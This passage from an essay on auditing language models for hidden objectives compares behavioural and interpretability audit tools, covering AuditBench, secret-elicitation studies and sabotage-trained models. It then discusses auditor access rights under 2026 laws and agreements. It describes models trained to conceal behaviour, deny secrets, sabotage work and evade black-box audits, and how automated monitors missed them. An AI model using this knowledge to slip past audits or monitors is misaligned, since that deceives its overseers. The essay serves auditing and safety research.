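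The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit up to ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
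| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. In each, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results together. The same techniques did not help when the agent had to write its own prompts.

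Five of the agent's tools used the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, the *logit lens*, and an *activation oracle*. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

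The models trained on conversations and with the stronger concealment were the hardest to audit. On these models, nine of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. The tools' usefulness also varied by behaviour. With Petri's transcripts, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it recognised exaggerated concern for animals in 37 runs, down from 60.

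AuditBench's scoring makes the agent look better than it is. The agent gets ten guesses, so it could include common faults, such as flattery, without investigating. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-positive rate, which would measure how often the agent reports hidden behaviours in a model that has none.

### Why a good tool may not help

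Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether the tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call a *tool-to-agent gap*.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway.

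A tool can also distract the agent using it. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these instead of the real one. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

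Finally, auditors have to interpret the evidence their tools return. One behaviour was to hard-code the answers to a programming problem's tests and present the result as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were close to the actual behaviour, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Samhi and Bartel's logic-bomb reports led a human analyst to malicious code within two minutes because the analyst could read the code at the reported location. A feature label indicates a topic, so the auditor still has to guess what the model does with it.

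The volume of output makes this harder. The autoencoder tool recorded the 50 most active features at every token of 50 prompts, which would produce 75,000 labels if each prompt had 30 tokens. The researchers needed several rounds of filtering, tuned on models whose behaviour they knew, before the agent could use the labels.

When the agent did receive a hint from an internal tool, it could succeed far more often. On an easy version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But two of the behavioural tools with a helper model reached 15. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in at least 14 of 16 runs.

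### Secrets under direct questioning

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of tool on smaller secrets. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third assumed in its answers that the user was a woman or, in another version, a man. A small language model then had to guess the secret.

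When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and writing the user's messages both led to correct guesses of the instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Both techniques need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window provides, and outside auditors may not have that control. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in these two cases, but less. No method did well on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

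Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker results of internal tools to the choice of input. A model can refuse to answer a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations contain little trace of the secret. The internal tools did better on ordinary requests that required the secret. Instrumented execution has the same coverage problem, although an auditor can think of an ordinary request more easily than an unknown trigger.

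The method used to choose autoencoder features is useful beyond this experiment. It multiplies a feature's average activity by log(1/*d*), where *d* is the fraction of tokens in general text on which the feature is active. A feature active on half of tokens gets a weight of 0.7, and one active on one in 10,000 gets 9.2. Like TriggerScope, the method looks for conditions that are rarely met.

A more recent comparison, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), removes a flaw that affects many of these tests. If a model will describe its own hidden rule when asked the right way, an internal tool may seem useful only because it prompted the auditor to ask. The researchers call this the *elicitation confounder*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each rule used one to four of the facts.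 Some models also learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

The auditor, again a language model, saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models' explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that inspects a model's internals. When explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients, which measure how much each fact affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a method for tracing circuits did not reliably improve accuracy, and their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which ones the decision depended on.

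Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision beyond what the recorded decisions and the model's explanation already provide. If *I* is 0.02, the best possible auditor gains at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully, *I* is zero and so is the gain. But an auditor who makes poor use of the explanation could still benefit from the tool.

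### Two readings of the same results

This evidence may mean that behavioural tools already account for most of auditors' success. They performed best in AuditBench and in Cywiński and colleagues' experiments. In Anthropic's original audit, ordinary data search matched the autoencoder at finding the decisive documents. Activation oracles, a newer internal tool, have so far not clearly helped investigating agents, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

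People who hold this view should change their minds if auditors using a tool that inspects a model's internals repeatedly found hidden behaviour that a behavioural audit with the same budget had missed. The auditors would have to work without hints about the answer, and the result would have to hold for models trained in several different ways. One such discovery in a widely used model, if behavioural tests then confirmed it, would probably be stronger evidence than dozens of cases where researchers had planted the behaviour.

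The opposing reading is that planted behaviours surface too easily for these tests to be informative. An auditor needs to look inside a model mainly when its outputs reveal nothing, and most test models' outputs reveal a lot. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it with behavioural tools (a correlation of 0.79). AuditBench's results also fell as models became less likely to state their behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results from such audits can vary greatly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether they apply to behaviour that nobody planted.

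*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some direct evidence that behavioural audits can fail. It reports that such audits found nothing unless the auditors knew whom a model secretly favoured, although monitoring the training data revealed signs of the loyalty.

But planted behaviours are also unusually easy for internal tools to detect, because narrow training can leave clear traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated inputs. For an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their kinds of model on little besides the secret, and internal tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Accidental side effects of training can also give a model away. An error in AuditBench's first training data made some models add an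 invented user message to their answers, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain them.

If the opposing reading is right, internal tools should also gain an advantage over behavioural tools as models reveal less. In AuditBench, they did worse than chat alone on the most secretive models. Pando is more favourable, but the advantage it reports is small, at 3 to 5 points on a two-billion-parameter model. Supporters of inspection should therefore accept two results as evidence against their view. The first is that behavioural tools keep finding objectives in models that never state them and that acquired them through long, varied training. The second is that internal tools still add nothing on such models. Researchers would need to agree beforehand on how rarely a model must state its objective to qualify, since otherwise anyone could dismiss a successful behavioural audit as too easy.

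For the models tested so far, the first reading fits the results better. The criticism of the tests is sound, but it only shows that the hard case hasn't been tested. It isn't evidence that current internal tools would succeed there.

### Scan, sandbox, reverse engineering

Malware analysts usually start with the methods that take the least effort. They scan a file for known signatures, run it in a sandbox if the scan is inconclusive, and reserve manual reverse engineering for the few programs that warrant it. Suppose a company receives 10,000 suspicious files, and reverse engineering takes two working days for each. Reverse engineering them all would take one analyst about 80 years. If scanning classifies 90% of them and a five-minute sandbox run classifies all but 20 of the rest, the company needs about 83 hours of sandbox time and 40 days of the analyst's time.

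Audits of language models have reported only a few costs.

| Audit | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model objective, best human team | One researcher, 90 minutes, with an autoencoder and the training data | Found the decisive documents |
| AuditBench, one run of the agent | 25,000 tokens of the agent's writing | 22% to 58% success, depending on the tool |
| Five models, some trained to sabotage | About 2,100 automated transcripts and up to two hours of one person's time | All five classified correctly |

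The last of these is the closest to a working triage system. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models. Petri generated the transcripts from about 700 instructions, and a researcher who did not know which models were which reviewed the results. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

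The automated report alone identified only one of the three. Petri had almost always scored the individual transcripts of sabotage correctly, but there were too few of them to change the averages much. If 10 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and all the others score 1, the average rises only from 1 to 1.04. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading all 2,100 at two minutes each would have taken 70 hours.

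This supports the first part of the malware analysts' order, in which broad automated testing comes before expert review. It also shows the danger of using an early stage as a filter, since a developer who stopped at the automated report would have cleared two sabotaging models. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained these models to hide their sabotage or to behave well when they recognised a test, so a real sabotaging model could be harder to catch.

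Searching the training data, if the auditor has it, is probably the easiest first step in auditing a model. Like a signature scan, the search doesn't require running what is being audited, but it can also find problems that nobody has seen before, as it did with the reward-model documents. A search that finds nothing is less informative if the objective came from many ordinary examples.

The audits don't support leaving internal inspection until last. Malware analysts leave reverse engineering until last because it is slow and because a skilled analyst can usually use it to establish what the code does. Internal tools for language models can be quick to use, but their results are less conclusive. Building a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but others have already published one for some models, and looking up features then takes little more compute than running the prompts. The features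 give a hint that may be wrong, so the auditor has to confirm it by testing the model's behaviour or altering its activations.

These tools are therefore more useful in the middle of an audit, when the auditor needs ideas about what to test. The agents that found the bottled-water habit and the scepticism about regulation used them this way. A developer with a handful of new models a year, rather than thousands of files a day, also doesn't need to filter most of them out and can use every method on each model.

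## A minimum standard for software testing, and the access AI auditors receive

A developer can use every available method on its own model, but an outside auditor can use only those that the developer's access terms allow. Nobody has settled which methods an adequate audit needs. Software developers, however, have a recommended minimum for testing. In May 2021, a US presidential order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 60 days to propose one. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) recommends eleven techniques.

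| Technique | Does the program run? | Failures it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | No | Weaknesses in the design |
| Automated testing | Usually | Checks that people skip or do inconsistently |
| Static code scanning | No | Common coding errors |
| Search for hard-coded secrets | No | Passwords and encryption keys left in the code |
| Built-in checks and protections | Partly | Errors that a compiler or run-time check can catch, such as misuse of memory |
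| Black-box tests | Yes | Departures from the specification, including on invalid inputs |
| Structural tests | Yes | Errors in code that the specification gives no reason to test |
| Historical tests | Yes | Old bugs that come back |
| Fuzzing | Yes | Failures on inputs that nobody thought of |
| Web application scanning, if relevant | Yes | Common weaknesses of web services |
| Checks on included code | Mostly not | Known flaws in other people's libraries |

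Static and dynamic methods appear together because they miss different flaws. A static scanner covers code that no test runs, but it detects only known kinds of mistake. Black-box tests, which are based on the specification, can expose a check that the programmer forgot to write. Special cases that the specification doesn't mention are covered by structural tests, which are based on the code. Static scanners missed Heartbleed, and ordinary tests of the heartbeat code would have missed it too. A black-box test with a false length would have caught it, as would fuzzing combined with a memory checker.

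The list is weaker against deliberately hidden code. A search for hard-coded secrets might have found the string that unlocked any phone running RemoteLock. Black and colleagues point out that running a program is unlikely to reveal such secrets. Against malicious code in general, they rely mainly on measures that protect the code from tampering. Checks on included code look for flaws already reported, so they could not have flagged XZ Utils before Freund's announcement.

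### What the minimum leaves open

Black and colleagues present the eleven techniques as a minimum and don't promise that software which passes them is secure. They recommend that tests execute at least 80% of a program's statements. A program with 10,000 statements can meet that target even if the tests never run 2,000 of them, and the text editor's one-line logic bomb could be among those 2,000. They also list neural-network code among the kinds of software that need additional, specialised testing, but don't discuss that testing further.

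No published study seems to have tested whether developers who follow these guidelines ship fewer flaws. Such a study would be hard to do because a company that tests more also finds and reports more flaws, so its record may look worse at first. The evidence for some individual techniques, such as fuzzing, is much better, so NIST's list is based on the record of individual techniques and on expert judgement about how to combine them.

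The standard also assumes that the tester has the source code. That is reasonable for a developer, but an outside auditor of an AI model may have access only to a chat window.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by what the auditor can see and do.

| Access | What the auditor has | Methods it adds |
|---|---|---|
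| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, searches without gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, run on the developer's systems | Gradient-based searches, interpretability tools, further training |
| White-box | The weights themselves | Copying the model |
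| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | Data searches and review of the developer's methods |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels. An auditor could have all the training records but no way to run the model, or the reverse.

Much of the evidence in the paper concerns attacks. Gradients make it far easier to find inputs that cause a failure, especially in image models. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. This partly supports the view that auditors don't need a model's weights, since they can sometimes use another model's instead. But that would not work for a planted backdoor, which the other model doesn't have.

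Further training can also expose abilities that a developer has only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite studies that almost entirely undid language models' safety measures by training the models on a small number of harmful examples. For outside-the-box access, they cite audits of widely used training sets, which found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

Their argument for interpretability is less convincing. They imagine an auditor checking whether a model flatters users according to their politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of sample conversations. That is true of an ideal classifier, but a real probe can miss information that a network plainly uses, as linear probes did with the onion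 code.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem supports the title's claim in principle, since it shows that some backdoors evade every efficient test based on queries alone. For hidden objectives, the blind audits support outside-the-box access more than white-box access. Training data was decisive in Anthropic's audit, while internal tools added little in AuditBench. The behavioural techniques that did best in AuditBench don't need the weights but need more than a chat window, so an access agreement should specify the interface as well as the level of access.

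*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Querying a model gives evidence about the system itself, works for any architecture and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The two papers are compatible, because a minimum need not be sufficient. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which audits models and would benefit from wider access, though this doesn't affect the technical arguments.

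### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Developers' main objection is that weights or methods could leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run white-box methods without holding the weights. An auditor could write tests against a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one, or work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. They acknowledge that a remote interface is hard to design, because even if the weights are withheld, an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of weights and activations.

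On trade secrets, the paper points to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements and legal penalties. It adds that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly recruit them. These remedies stop an auditor from leaking information, but they don't settle what an auditor may publish, which became the main dispute in 2026. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

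Casper and colleagues' weakest reply is to the objection about cost. Sharing a developer's training code can save an auditor weeks or months of work, but they concede that audits need expensive computing and rare expertise, and that looking for problems may never pay for itself. Google raised a different objection in 2021, arguing to European legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

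### What auditors can demand in late 2026

| Law or commitment | Running the model | Looking inside it | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the regulator | Source code and other technical means | On request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not specified | Not specified | Whatever the audit reasonably requires |
| California AB 1405 | No right | No right | No right |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Yes | Internal systems, but not the architecture | Roughly what its own risk teams see |
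| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research | Agreed models | Intermediate versions of those models | Code, data and some training logs |

The EU's AI Act provides the clearest legal power to examine a model. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or when it can't determine from documents whether the developer has complied with the Act. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. This power has applied since August 2026, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. Private auditors can't invoke this power. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms.

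Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028 at the earliest, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they meet the law's obligations and to assess their internal controls. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An auditor might argue that this includes the model, but the audit checks whether the developer followed its published safety framework, not whether the model has a hidden objective. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the state itself has no explicit right to see the unredacted audit report.

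California's AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits the internal controls that state law requires for an AI system must register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives these auditors no right of access, but requires them to report any material gaps in the access they had. They must also follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A companion law, SB 813, covers organisations that verify AI systems' compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive.

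The widest access comes from voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR can also dispute a redaction publicly. NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as off limits. Without the architecture, METR can't compare a model's computation graph with its intended design. This comparison is one of the few static checks that can give a firm answer.

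OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research lab Transluce. Apollo's task is the closest to a search for hidden objectives. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. They will look at training, tests and use inside the company.

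Apollo's access is narrower than Altman promised. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which also selects the employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. It can also limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not meet the commitment to employee-level access, which is correct on the published terms.

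Access to documents can be useful even when nobody tests the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. A review like this can expose a weak argument for safety, but it can't establish how the model would behave.

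### A first list for AI audits

None of these laws names a technique that an auditor must use. AI auditing doesn't yet have enough validated methods for a list as broad as NIST's, but an auditor looking for backdoors or hidden objectives could justify five entries today:

1. **Check the files.** Scan the model's files for code that runs on loading, verify signatures, and compare the computation graph with the intended design. This covers tampering in the supply chain but not behaviour stored in the weights.
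2. **Search the training data.** Use both keywords and semantic search. This covers poisoned examples and documents that teach an objective, but it may miss an objective that came from many ordinary texts.
3. **Test behaviour widely, then read the worst cases.** Run automated conversations, including some where the auditor writes part of the model's answer, and have a person read the transcripts with the highest scores, as Treutlein and colleagues did.
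4. **Repeat old failures.** Run every prompt that exposed an earlier fault on each new version. A developer can train a model to pass these particular prompts, so the auditor should keep some of them secret.
5. **Vary the realism.** Run the same scene in more and less believable versions and report any difference, since a model that recognises tests may pass all the others.

The second entry requires outside-the-box access, and the graph comparison in the first requires the architecture. The rest need only a flexible way to query the model. An auditor should also state how many tests they ran and what distribution they drew them from, because a clean result means little without both.

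Probes and sparse autoencoders belong on the list only as sources of ideas for further tests, because nobody has established how often they raise false alarms in an audit of an unfamiliar model. Weight analysis needs many labelled examples of similar models, which don't exist for the largest language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner is promising, but they tested it on only two kinds of backdoor. AI auditing has no equivalent of the 80% coverage target, because neuron coverage doesn't show which behaviour a test has missed.

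Fuzzers and static scanners have found thousands of flaws that nobody planted, whereas most of the evidence for AI auditing methods comes from behaviour that researchers planted in the models. Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers often judged interpretability tools by intuition and had few benchmarks tied to practical tasks. AuditBench has since improved on this.

California's registry may make the gap easier to see. Auditors who register must describe the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Starting in 2029, the state will publish these descriptions, except for trade secrets.
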